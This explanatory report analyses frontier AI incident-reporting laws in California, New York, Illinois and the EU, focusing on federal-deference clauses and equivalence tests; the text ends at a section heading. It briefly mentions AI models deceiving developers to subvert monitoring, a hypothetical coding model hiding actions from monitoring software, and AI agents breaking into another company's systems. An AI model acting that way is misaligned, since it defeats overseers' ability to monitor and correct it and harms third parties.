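# Federal-deference clauses and cross-border sharing of confidential frontier AI safety reports

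## What frontier AI developers report in confidence, and to whom

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose models, able to write, program and reason across many subjects. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) passed laws that require these companies to tell public authorities about certain dangers and accidents. The companies must publish some of this information, and they file the rest in confidence.

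A company can fall under all four laws, so a single accident may require several reports with different deadlines and definitions. A state may accept a report made under federal rules instead of requiring a separate one, and an authority that holds a report may pass it to another authority, at home or abroad. How well either arrangement works depends on what the reports contain and who has to file them.

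### Who must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to "frontier models". The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as models trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

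New York and Illinois adopted California's two figures. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used different ones, based on what a developer spent on computing, but the legislature rewrote it to follow California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two statutes, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives thresholds identical to California's. The New York and California laws differ slightly in territorial reach, since the New York act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, while California's SB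 53 has no such express limit.

The revenue threshold determines which confidential reports a company must file. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones must also send regular summaries of the risks from their own use of their models. The threshold also affects enforcement, because in both California and New York the clause on civil penalties for a missed incident report covers only large frontier developers. So a smaller developer that doesn't report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face that fine.

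The computing threshold may matter more. A model trained with no more than 10^26 operations, including later stages of training, is not a "frontier model" in any of the three states, however capable it is, so developers do not have to report an incident that involves only such a model. SB 53 only encourages them to report such incidents. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

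The EU sets a lower threshold. Its AI Act places the duty to report on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. There is no revenue test. However, the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page exclude from the term "general-purpose AI model" any model used for research, development or prototyping before its release on the market. A model that a company has not yet released may therefore fall outside the European rules, whereas the American state laws expressly cover internal use.

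### What they file

The states take two kinds of confidential filing. The first is a short incident report that gives the date, why the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public may also file one. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a secure online portal for these reports and, on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites both developers and the public to use it in confidence.

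The other filing is the internal-use summary, which covers any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from its own use of its frontier models. It is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer sets any alternative schedule and informs Cal OES, but in New York and Illinois the authority must agree to it.

Developers publish more than they report in these filings. Large developers must post a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and every frontier developer must issue a transparency report with each new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from these documents. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, and its authorities will receive the redacted version of the auditor's report.

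In the EU, a provider must report serious incidents under Article 55 of the AI Act. Under Article 53, it must also draw up technical documentation of the model, including training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. Reports go to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and is part of the European Commission, so a report to the Office is legally a report to the Commission. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as medical devices or hiring. The two reporting duties are easy to confuse because both use the term "serious incident". Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the Article 73 duty but not the one for general-purpose models.

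### Critical safety incidents and serious incidents

The event that triggers a report in California, New York and Illinois is a *critical safety incident*. The three statutes define it in the same terms, and any one of four situations is enough:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or their modification or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
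- A catastrophic risk materialises and harm results.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or assault without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

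Under these terms, the theft of a model's weights is not reportable if nobody is hurt. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers and does $200 million of damage, without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer, would probably not qualify either. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The definition may soon widen. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), an announcement of 18 November, includes expanded incident reporting among its recommendations for new legislation.

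The EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* by its outcome. Article 3(49) covers any incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU amended other parts of Article 3 in 2026, but the consolidated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows this definition unchanged.

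Suppose a chatbot built on a large model gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, and the patient dies. This is a serious incident in the EU, where one death that an AI system caused, even indirectly, is enough. It is not a critical safety incident in California, because no one tampered with the weights, the chatbot deceived nobody, its operators never lost control of it, and one death is far below the threshold of 50. Now suppose a company's staff discover that a model they use for programming has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, and they stop it before any damage occurs. California's definition may well apply if the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but the EU's does not, because none of the four outcomes it covers has occurred.

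The two regimes will often collect reports on different events, so a regulator on one side of the Atlantic cannot assume that its counterpart has a report on the same accident.

### Recipients and deadlines

| Law | Event | Recipient | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 1 January 2027 |
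| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and Illinois uses a similar test. If a developer forms that belief and confirms the incident on the same day, 1 March 2027, its reports are due in New York and Illinois by 4 March and in California by 16 March. For a company that operates in all three states, the shortest deadline is in effect the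 national one, though California may still learn of the incident last.

All three states have a separate rule for emergencies. If a developer finds that an incident is about to put someone's life at risk or threatens serious bodily harm, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority can be different from the office that receives ordinary reports.

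California can fine developers up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Why the reports are confidential

California's constitution gives the public a right of access to official records, and a law that limits this right must state its reasons. SB 53 therefore includes a formal finding that the reports may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an ..." if made public. For example, an account of how a model got past its developer's safeguards could help someone else bypass them.

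Trade secrets are another reason. An internal-use summary may reveal what an unreleased model can do and how the company uses it in research, which competitors would want to know. Under SB 53, officials must weigh trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before they forward an incident report.

Confidentiality can also make reports more candid. The state laws depend on companies to describe their own failures, since the companies hold most of the evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how California is implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy while government bodies check what the industry tells them. A developer that expects its report to appear in newspapers or a lawsuit has a strong incentive to write as little as the law allows.

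Outside researchers cannot check these reports because they never see them. The reports are exempt from public-records requests in California and New York, and Article 78 of the AI Act binds the European authorities to confidentiality. The public instead gets a yearly summary of the incidents each state has reviewed, with names removed and figures combined, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. With so few developers in the field, it may not be hard to guess which ones were involved.

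### Deference, preemption and onward transmission

Three relations between governments come up throughout this subject and are easy to confuse. For example, a federal agency might introduce its own rule on AI incident reports.

*Deference* means that a state accepts compliance with the federal rule as compliance with its own. The state must first find the federal requirements "substantially equivalent" to its own or stricter, and then formally approve the rule. A developer may then choose to rely on it. The state duty remains, so a developer that relies on the federal rule but fails to meet it also violates state law. The law firm Cooley calls this arrangement "federal reciprocity", and Morrison Foerster calls it "interoperability".

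*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. Congress may provide for this expressly, or a court may infer it, for instance because the two laws conflict. Where federal law preempts a reporting requirement, the developer no longer owes the state a report, and the state has no choice. SB 53 has a clause that withdraws the act wherever federal law preempts it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes an executive order that created a task force to litigate against state AI laws and tied some federal funding to their enforcement. The White House has since urged Congress to preempt those laws. Cooley advises that they remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

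In *onward transmission*, an agency that has received a developer's report sends a copy to another agency, as when Cal OES forwards a report to the federal agency. The developer's obligations to each government stay the same, but more people now have the confidential information, and the second agency may have different disclosure rules.

The deference clauses in California, New York and Illinois refer only to federal laws, regulations and guidance documents, so a report to the EU's AI Office cannot replace a report to any of these states. For a European regulator to see what a developer reported to California, or for California to see what it reported in Europe, either the developer or the authority that received the report must share it.

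## How a state accepts a federal report in place of its own

California wrote its deference clause first, and New York and Illinois later adapted the wording. The basic procedure is the same in all three states, but the clauses differ in how much of the state law a federal document can replace and in whether the state still receives the report.

### California's clause, step by step

The clause is subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, in the text published by the legal website Counsel Stack. It begins by allowing Cal OES to adopt regulations that designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents. Because the wording is "may", Cal OES can decline to designate a federal document that plainly qualifies.

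To qualify, the federal document must be substantially equivalent to California's law on incident reporting, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to the state.

A developer that wants to use the designated federal standard declares this to Cal OES and doesn't need the agency's consent. The clause sets no form or minimum duration for the declaration, so a developer could in principle follow the federal standard for one incident and return to the state's procedure for the next.

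From then on, the law treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 "to the extent that" it meets the designated standard. Suppose the federal standard requires a first report within three days and a fuller one within thirty, and the developer files only the first. On a strict reading of "to the extent that", the developer gets credit for the first report, which may be all it needs, since California requires only one report and leaves amendments optional. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) paraphrases the phrase as "so long as". On that looser reading, the developer loses the protection altogether because it didn't file the second report.

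The choice between these readings matters less than it might, because the clause also makes any failure to meet the designated standard a violation of SB 53. Failing to file the second report would therefore violate California law, even though California does not otherwise require one. Federal guidance is not usually binding, but under this rule a developer that has elected to follow a designated guidance document can violate state law by departing from it.

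The election ends when the developer withdraws it or when Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must revoke a designation once the federal document stops qualifying, for example because a federal agency extends its deadline from ten days to six months. The clause has no transitional rule for developers relying on the old standard. Suppose the federal deadline was 30 days and Cal OES revoked the designation on 1 June. A developer still preparing its federal report on an incident it discovered on 10 May would already be a week past California's 15-day deadline. The public notice that normally comes before a change of regulation in California would give some warning, but it wouldn't settle which deadline applied.

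### What California keeps and what it may lose

The clause covers only the duties in "this section", meaning section 22757.13. The duty to send internal-use summaries is in section 22757.12(d), which Cal OES prints on the web page for its reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A large developer that chose the federal route for incidents would still have to send California these summaries and publish its framework and transparency reports.

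Section 22757.13 requires Cal OES to set up a confidential way of receiving the summaries and to limit which staff can see them. These duties belong to the agency, and a developer's compliance with a federal rule does not affect them. The clause is easy to misread on this point because the section mentions the summaries.

The federal-deference clause covers the 24-hour emergency warning because the warning requirement is in section 22757.13. A federal rule without a similar warning might fail the equivalence test. If Cal OES designated such a rule anyway, a developer could argue that SB 53 no longer required it to alert the local police to an imminent danger, though other laws might.

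California might not receive ordinary incident reports at all. Suppose a designated federal rule sends reports to a federal agency, and a developer has elected to follow that rule. If the developer loses control of a model and a technician is hurt, reporting to the agency on time fully meets California's requirement, and the developer owes Cal OES no copy. Cal OES could ask the agency for the report, but the clause does not entitle Cal OES to receive it.

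Cal OES also relies on these reports for its yearly public summary, which covers the incidents it has reviewed. If most developers took the federal route, the summary would shrink even if the number of incidents stayed the same, and a legislator reading it might conclude that the models had become safer.

Enforcement would be harder too. A developer that breaks the federal standard also violates California law, but California would have difficulty finding out about the violation. It would depend on the federal agency, employees, or members of the public, who may report incidents themselves. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they take certain concerns to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis (2025). That protection would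 matter more under deference, because an employee might be California's only source of information.

### New York and Illinois

New York's clause, section 1422(8) to (10) in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats most of California's wording, with two important changes.

New York's clause lets a federal document replace only "subdivision three", which covers the 72-hour incident report and the 24-hour emergency warning. The internal-use summaries are in subdivision two of the same section. If New York had used California's phrase "this section", it would have let a federal incident rule displace the summaries too.

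The other change requires developers that take the federal route to send the New York office copies of any critical safety incident reports that the federal standard requires, at the same time as they send them to the federal authorities. California has no such requirement, although its designation and declaration are like New York's and Cooley describes the New York mechanism as mirroring California's.

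Under the copy rule, New York could learn more than it would from its own short form. If the federal standard required a long technical account with later updates, the office would receive all of it. It might also learn less in some respects. For example, New York's form has a question about whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model, and a federal form might not.

The rule also makes deference less useful to a developer, which would write one report instead of two but still send it to two governments. It has no exception for a report that federal law forbids the developer to share, such as one containing classified information. Federal law would prevail in a direct conflict, but the state text has no procedure for handling one.

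Illinois departs further from California. Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security to designate one or more qualifying federal documents, in consultation with the Attorney General. The agency makes the designation on its website, without adopting a regulation, and must also publish there how developers declare an election.

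Illinois's duty to designate comes with a harder test. The federal document must match Illinois on incident reporting and address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the whole Illinois act. It must also require large developers to undergo independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, singles out the audit condition as the notable addition. If no federal document meets the test, the agency cannot lawfully designate one, and the duty has no practical effect. Illinois may therefore designate later than California or New York, even though it is the only one of the three required to designate.

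The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement begins a year later. The clause makes no allowance for this gap, so throughout 2027 a federal rule would apparently have to require audits that Illinois did not yet require.

In Illinois, a developer that follows the designated standard complies with "this Act", again "to the extent that" it meets the standard. The phrase matters far more here than in California, because the act covers not only incident reporting but also frameworks, transparency reports, audits, internal-use summaries, ownership disclosures and whistleblower protections. The phrase probably means that the federal standard replaces only the state duties it addresses. If it meant only "so long as", a developer could follow a federal rule on incidents and audits and stop sending its quarterly summaries. It could even claim to comply with the act's whistleblower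 protections, however it had treated whistleblowers. The legislature is unlikely to have meant that. Morrison Foerster reads the clause as covering the framework, the audits and the incident reports, and does not mention the summaries.

Illinois has no copy rule, so a developer might argue that a federal audit also frees it from sending the state its auditor's report. The Illinois agency and Attorney General could therefore lose access to more information than California would.

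| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Section 22757.13(h) to (j) | Section 1422(8) to (10) | Section 17 |
| Must the agency designate? | No ("may") | No ("may") | Yes ("shall"), if a document qualifies |
| Method | Regulation | Regulation | Notice on the agency's website |
| What the federal document must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, approach to catastrophic risk, independent audits |
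| State duties it can replace | Incident reports and emergency warnings | Incident reports and emergency warnings | Potentially any duty in the act, "to the extent" the developer meets the standard |
| Internal-use summaries | Still due | Still due | Unclear |
| Copy of the federal report to the state | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |
| If the document stops qualifying | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must update its online guidance |

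The row on lost qualification obscures a gap in the Illinois text. In California and New York, a developer loses its protection when the designation is revoked. In Illinois, the text ends that protection only when the developer withdraws its own election. A developer there could argue that it was still in compliance after the agency had removed the federal document from its website. The agency would answer that the document was no longer "designated". That is probably the better view, but the California and New York provisions rule out the developer's argument.

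### A missed federal deadline

The hardest question about these clauses arises when the federal deadline is shorter than the state's. Suppose Cal OES has designated a federal rule that requires a report within 72 hours of discovery, and a developer has declared that it will follow the rule. The developer discovers an incident on 1 March 2027, so its federal report is due on 4 March. Its staff spend several days arguing over whether the incident qualifies, and the developer sends the report to the federal agency and, as a precaution, to Cal OES on 9 March. If it had not chosen to follow the federal rule, it would have had until 16 March.

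The developer has probably violated California law, even though its report reached Cal OES a week before the ordinary deadline and satisfied the state's own reporting rule. Under the deference clause, failing to meet the designated standard is itself a violation, with no exception for a developer that meets the state deadline.

The developer's lawyers could reply that the election only adds a second way to comply, so a company that has met the state's own requirement has committed no violation. This reading fits the clause's purpose of sparing developers duplicate duties. But it would make the sentence on violations almost redundant, because that sentence would apply only to developers that had also missed the state deadline, and they would be in breach without it. Courts tend to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

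Whether the developer can escape by withdrawing its election depends on when it withdraws. If it withdraws on 3 March, before the federal deadline, it returns to the ordinary procedure at once, since the clause requires no notice, and has until 16 March to report to Cal OES. The drafting is slightly flawed, because withdrawal expressly ends the developer's protection but the separate sentence on violations has no end point. Read literally, that sentence would still apply to a developer that had left the federal route, which would make leaving pointless. A court would be unlikely to accept this reading.

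Withdrawing on 5 March is too late to undo the violation, which occurred when the federal deadline passed, because nothing in the clause makes a withdrawal retroactive. The developer should still report to Cal OES by 16 March, because missing that date too could add a second violation. Withdrawal also does not affect the federal duty, so if the federal rule is binding, the developer remains liable under it.

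The penalty would probably be small. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's bill analysis (2025), the amount depends on the severity of the violation, and a report that arrives five days late under one rule but a week early under the other is a minor violation.

New York and Illinois already have 72-hour deadlines, so a developer that missed a 72-hour federal deadline would normally have missed theirs too, and the election would have made little difference. The problem would arise in these states only if the federal deadline were shorter than 72 hours. Their agencies also have more control over late withdrawals. The New York office could require notice under its broad rulemaking power, which Cooley contrasts with California's law. Illinois lets its agency set the withdrawal procedure on its website.

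In California, a developer that elects the federal route avoids filing one short form, but any lapse under the federal standard could then also violate state law. Without that election, a developer that misses a federal deadline answers only to the federal government. The election hardly seems worth the risk, unless the developer mainly wants to avoid giving its report to a second government.

### Who asked for California's clause

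The clause entered SB 53 late in the bill's passage. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, the amendments of 5 September 2025 created the law's present scheme. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the power to designate federal documents in its summary of the amended bill. Earlier versions would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General, not to Cal OES.

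OpenAI had asked for something similar, but much broader, 25 days earlier. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Lehane pointed out that OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and was already working with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models by agreement with developers.

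Lehane argued that separate state rules would duplicate what the EU and the federal government already required. He said federal agencies could also run tests that a state "simply cannot do", because the tests need access to sensitive information and national security expertise. He added that burdens on American companies would help their Chinese competitors, which were unlikely to obey state laws.

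The argument about expertise is the strongest of these, but it applies more to testing models than to reporting incidents. A state office does not need classified knowledge to receive a short account of an accident, though it may need help judging how serious it was.

Critics saw the request as a way out of regulation. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described it as a "free pass" for any company to ignore California's rules if it met looser ones elsewhere. It also quoted Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

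The enacted clause gave OpenAI only a small part of what it wanted. It does not accept European documents, and a private testing agreement with a federal agency is not, on its face, a law, regulation or guidance document. The clause covers only incident reports, while OpenAI had asked in its letter for relief from the state's requirements in general. OpenAI also proposed that a company could comply by signing, but under the clause a company violates state law if it doesn't meet the standard.

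The governor's office probably influenced the clause. Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the news site CalMatters that the office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) justified the clause by writing that overseeing AI safety, particularly where it touches national security, involves joint work with the federal government. He added that if Washington adopts standards at least as protective as California's, the state should make sure that businesses do not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He wrote that SB 53 meets this obligation by "authorizing a compliance pathway for critical incident-reporting requirements", and he encouraged the legislature to make further adjustments if federal standards arrive.

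It is unclear who drafted the clause and whether OpenAI's letter prompted it. The Assembly committee's analysis lists thirteen changes the legislature made to address opponents' concerns, including a tenfold cut in the maximum penalty and the removal of independent audits. The deference clause is not on the list. That is weak evidence against the idea that lawmakers added it as a concession to industry, although the list might also have omitted a clause that the governor's office negotiated.

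Companies on both sides of the debate favoured federal standards. Anthropic supported California's bill and welcomed its signing, but its head of policy, Jack Clark, said federal standards "remain essential" to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). OpenAI, which had not endorsed the bill, told reporters that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government" (Fortune, 2025).

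New York adopted the clause in its 2026 amendments, and Illinois followed with its own version. By then OpenAI had changed its approach to the states. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised all three laws and urged other states to copy their main elements, including incident reporting and independent audits, until Congress sets a national standard. But he argued that states should leave highly technical reviews and major national security risks to federal experts.

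### An Illinois bill that would have accepted European commitments

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, contained an idea close to OpenAI's first request, but it had not become law as of April 2026. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, deals with liability and does not require incident reports. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that its frontier model caused or materially enabled. These are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by the model that would be a crime if a human did it. The protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

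A developer that had produced a similar protocol could instead meet the publication conditions in one of two ways. It could agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Or it could sign an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, including tests of cyber and biological risks. That agreement also had to let the government release information from its evaluations of models already available to the public. The bill required developers that chose the federal agreement, but not those that chose the European code, to certify this to the state's Attorney General.

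Unlike the three enacted clauses, SB 3444 would have accepted a foreign standard. More importantly, it would have accepted a developer's promise to follow that standard. If a developer signed the European code and then failed to tell the AI Office about a serious incident, the EU could take action against it, but in Illinois the developer would still have "agreed" to be bound. The bill had no counterpart to California's rule that failing the outside standard violates state law. The promise would also have been easy for most of the companies concerned. Transformer noted in September 2025 that most frontier developers, except Meta, had already signed the code.

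The bill contained two further kinds of deference that the enacted clauses lack. It would have accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar safety framework, so a developer could have used its California paperwork in Illinois. It would also have stopped applying entirely once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, even weaker ones. Under SB 315, the law Illinois did enact, the agency must compare the federal document with the state's own requirements before accepting it.

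### No known designations so far

As of early December 2026, neither Cal OES nor the New York office is known to have proposed or adopted a designation. In September, Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step for state agencies and mentioned no proposal in any of the three states. In May, the Cal OES reporting page had no way for a developer to declare that it would follow a federal standard instead.

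New York and Illinois have had less time to act because their laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois's duty to designate also begins on that date, even if no federal document exists that could satisfy it.

The main obstacle is that Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier AI. Until a state makes a designation under these clauses, no developer can use them, and a company that reports a critical safety incident to a federal agency must still report it separately to Cal OES.

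## Which federal requirements could count as equivalent

All three deference clauses depend on the phrase "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than", which none of the laws defines. Each state's agency will have to decide how close a federal requirement must be to the state's own. The agencies may reach different answers about the same federal rule because each will compare it with different state duties.

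### What an agency has to compare

A federal reporting rule can differ from a state's in what triggers a report, when it is due, what it must contain, which companies must file it, which authority receives it, and whether the rule is binding.

The trigger matters most, since it determines whether anyone files a report. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, is hard to compare with the state laws because its trigger is broader in one respect and narrower in another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident does not require actual harm, but leaves out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. The draft would probably treat the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody came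 to harm, while the state laws would not. The state laws, but not the draft, would require a report if a model materially increased catastrophic risk by hiding its actions from monitoring software.

The statutes don't specify whether extra breadth in one place makes up for a gap in another, but in this case it probably shouldn't. Deception is the only one of the four state triggers that doesn't require that someone has already been harmed, so a federal rule without it would miss the cases that give the earliest warning. The damage from a mistaken designation might still be limited, because the phrase "to the extent that" would let Cal OES argue that developers must still report to it any deception the federal rule doesn't cover.

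When a deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. A federal rule that gave developers 72 hours after they *confirmed* an incident would look identical to New York's, but reports could arrive much later, because New York's 72 hours can start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. If a developer's staff had good reason to believe on 1 March that an incident had occurred, but confirmed it on 10 March, the New York report would be due on 4 March and the federal one on 13 March.

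The contents of the report matter less, partly because of how New York drafted its law. California puts its list of required contents in the same section that the federal rule has to match. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) puts the list in subdivision one but requires the federal rule to match only subdivision three, so on a strict reading the New York office need not compare contents at all. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* requires the federal rule to match the whole act, so the contents clearly count. Even where they count, the contents will seldom decide a case, because the state forms are so short that almost any serious federal form would require more.

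Differences in who must report also matter less than they seem to, because each company decides for itself whether to take the federal route. The June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, whereas the states require incident reports from every frontier developer. If federal law did not cover a frontier developer with $20 million in revenue, that company would keep reporting to the states.

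The federal document does not have to require a report to the state, but the statutes do not specify who must receive it. A federal guidance document that recommended reporting to an industry body might satisfy California's text, although the state would then be accepting a report that no public authority had seen. New York's copy rule refers to "sending them to federal authorities", so the legislature evidently assumed that a federal authority would receive the reports.

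### The rule's purpose

A federal rule could match the state's on all these points and still not qualify, because the document must also be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, a much shorter deadline than California's 15 days. But the rule exists to inform investors, so Cal OES could not designate it even if its trigger were broad enough.

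A document can meet the condition even if catastrophic risk isn't its main purpose, so a general AI law with a chapter on extreme risks could qualify. A law about biased hiring software could not, because "catastrophic risk" is defined with high thresholds for death, injury and damage. The June draft used similar thresholds but, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, did not require the harm to come from a single incident. That difference shouldn't disqualify the draft, since a rule that also covers harm accumulated over many incidents still covers the states' narrower category.

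An agency would look for the intention in the document's stated aims and definitions, so federal drafters could satisfy the condition fairly easily. Illinois's version is harder to satisfy. The document must address the risk in ways substantially equivalent to the state's act, so a sentence in a preamble would not be enough.

### Whether voluntary guidance can qualify

Voluntary guidance can probably qualify in California and New York. Both statutes name guidance documents and accept a document that "imposes or states" standards, and guidance typically states standards without imposing them. The clauses also let a developer comply by "meeting the standards stated", which would be an odd phrase if only binding rules counted.

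A company that elects to follow designated guidance must then comply with it, and a company that makes no election remains under the state's ordinary rule. Every developer therefore has a binding duty, which answers the objection that a recommendation can never be equivalent to a duty because companies are free to ignore it.

New York's copy rule covers incident reports "required by such federal standards". A developer might argue that voluntary guidance doesn't require any reports, so the developer owes the state no copies. The argument is weak because it would defeat the rule's purpose, but the New York office could remove any doubt in the regulation that designates the guidance.

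Illinois's clause also accepts a document that "imposes or states" incident-reporting standards, but it differs because the document must *require* large developers to undergo independent audits. Guidance that only recommended audits would probably not qualify. The change from "imposes or states" to "require" within the same list of conditions suggests that the legislature wanted a binding audit rule, although it may just be loose drafting.

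Guidance is also less practical to designate, because a federal agency can usually rewrite it much faster than a regulation. A state that had designated the old version might soon have to revoke that designation. Cal OES could reduce this risk by designating a particular dated version.

### A ten-day federal rule in three states

Suppose Congress passes a law, with the stated purpose of reducing catastrophic risk, that requires developers to report the states' four kinds of incident to a federal agency within ten days of discovery. The law also includes the 24-hour emergency warning but doesn't require audits.

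The rule could pass in California, because ten days is stricter than fifteen. Cal OES would still be free not to designate it.

A federal rule with a ten-day deadline should not count as equivalent in New York, because ten days is 240 hours, more than three times the state's limit. The word "substantially" leaves room for small differences, and the New York office might reasonably accept a deadline of 80 hours. A developer's lawyers could argue for judging the federal rule as a whole, particularly if it required fuller reports than the state does. But the deadline is one of the few things in subdivision three, and the legislature found that timely reporting is "essential to ensure that public authorities are promptly informed" of risks, according to the New York State Senate's text of the act. The office would have trouble defending its decision in court if it treated the deadline as a detail.

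In Illinois the rule should fail twice, on the deadline and on the missing audits.

If a developer discovered an incident on 1 March 2027 and knew at once that it qualified, its reports to New York and Illinois would be due on 4 March and its federal report on 11 March, so the federal agency might be the last to learn of the incident. By choosing the federal route in California, the developer would avoid one short form but would still have to prepare reports for the other two states within 72 hours.

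If Congress cut the deadline to 72 hours from reasonable belief, the rule could count as equivalent in New York but still would not in Illinois. Adding an audit requirement might not be enough for Illinois, because the audits must be as strict as the state's own. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires annual audits by an auditor who has no financial interest in the developer and has access to unredacted documents.

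The Illinois condition requires the federal audits to cover incident reporting, but the state's own audits check compliance with Section 10, which deals mainly with safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in Section 15. An Illinois auditor would review the framework's description of how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but the act doesn't clearly require the auditor to check whether the developer reported them. A federal rule that copied the Illinois audit word for word might fail the Illinois test. The agency would probably avoid that result by interpreting the framework audit broadly.

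### CAISI's agreements and the White House

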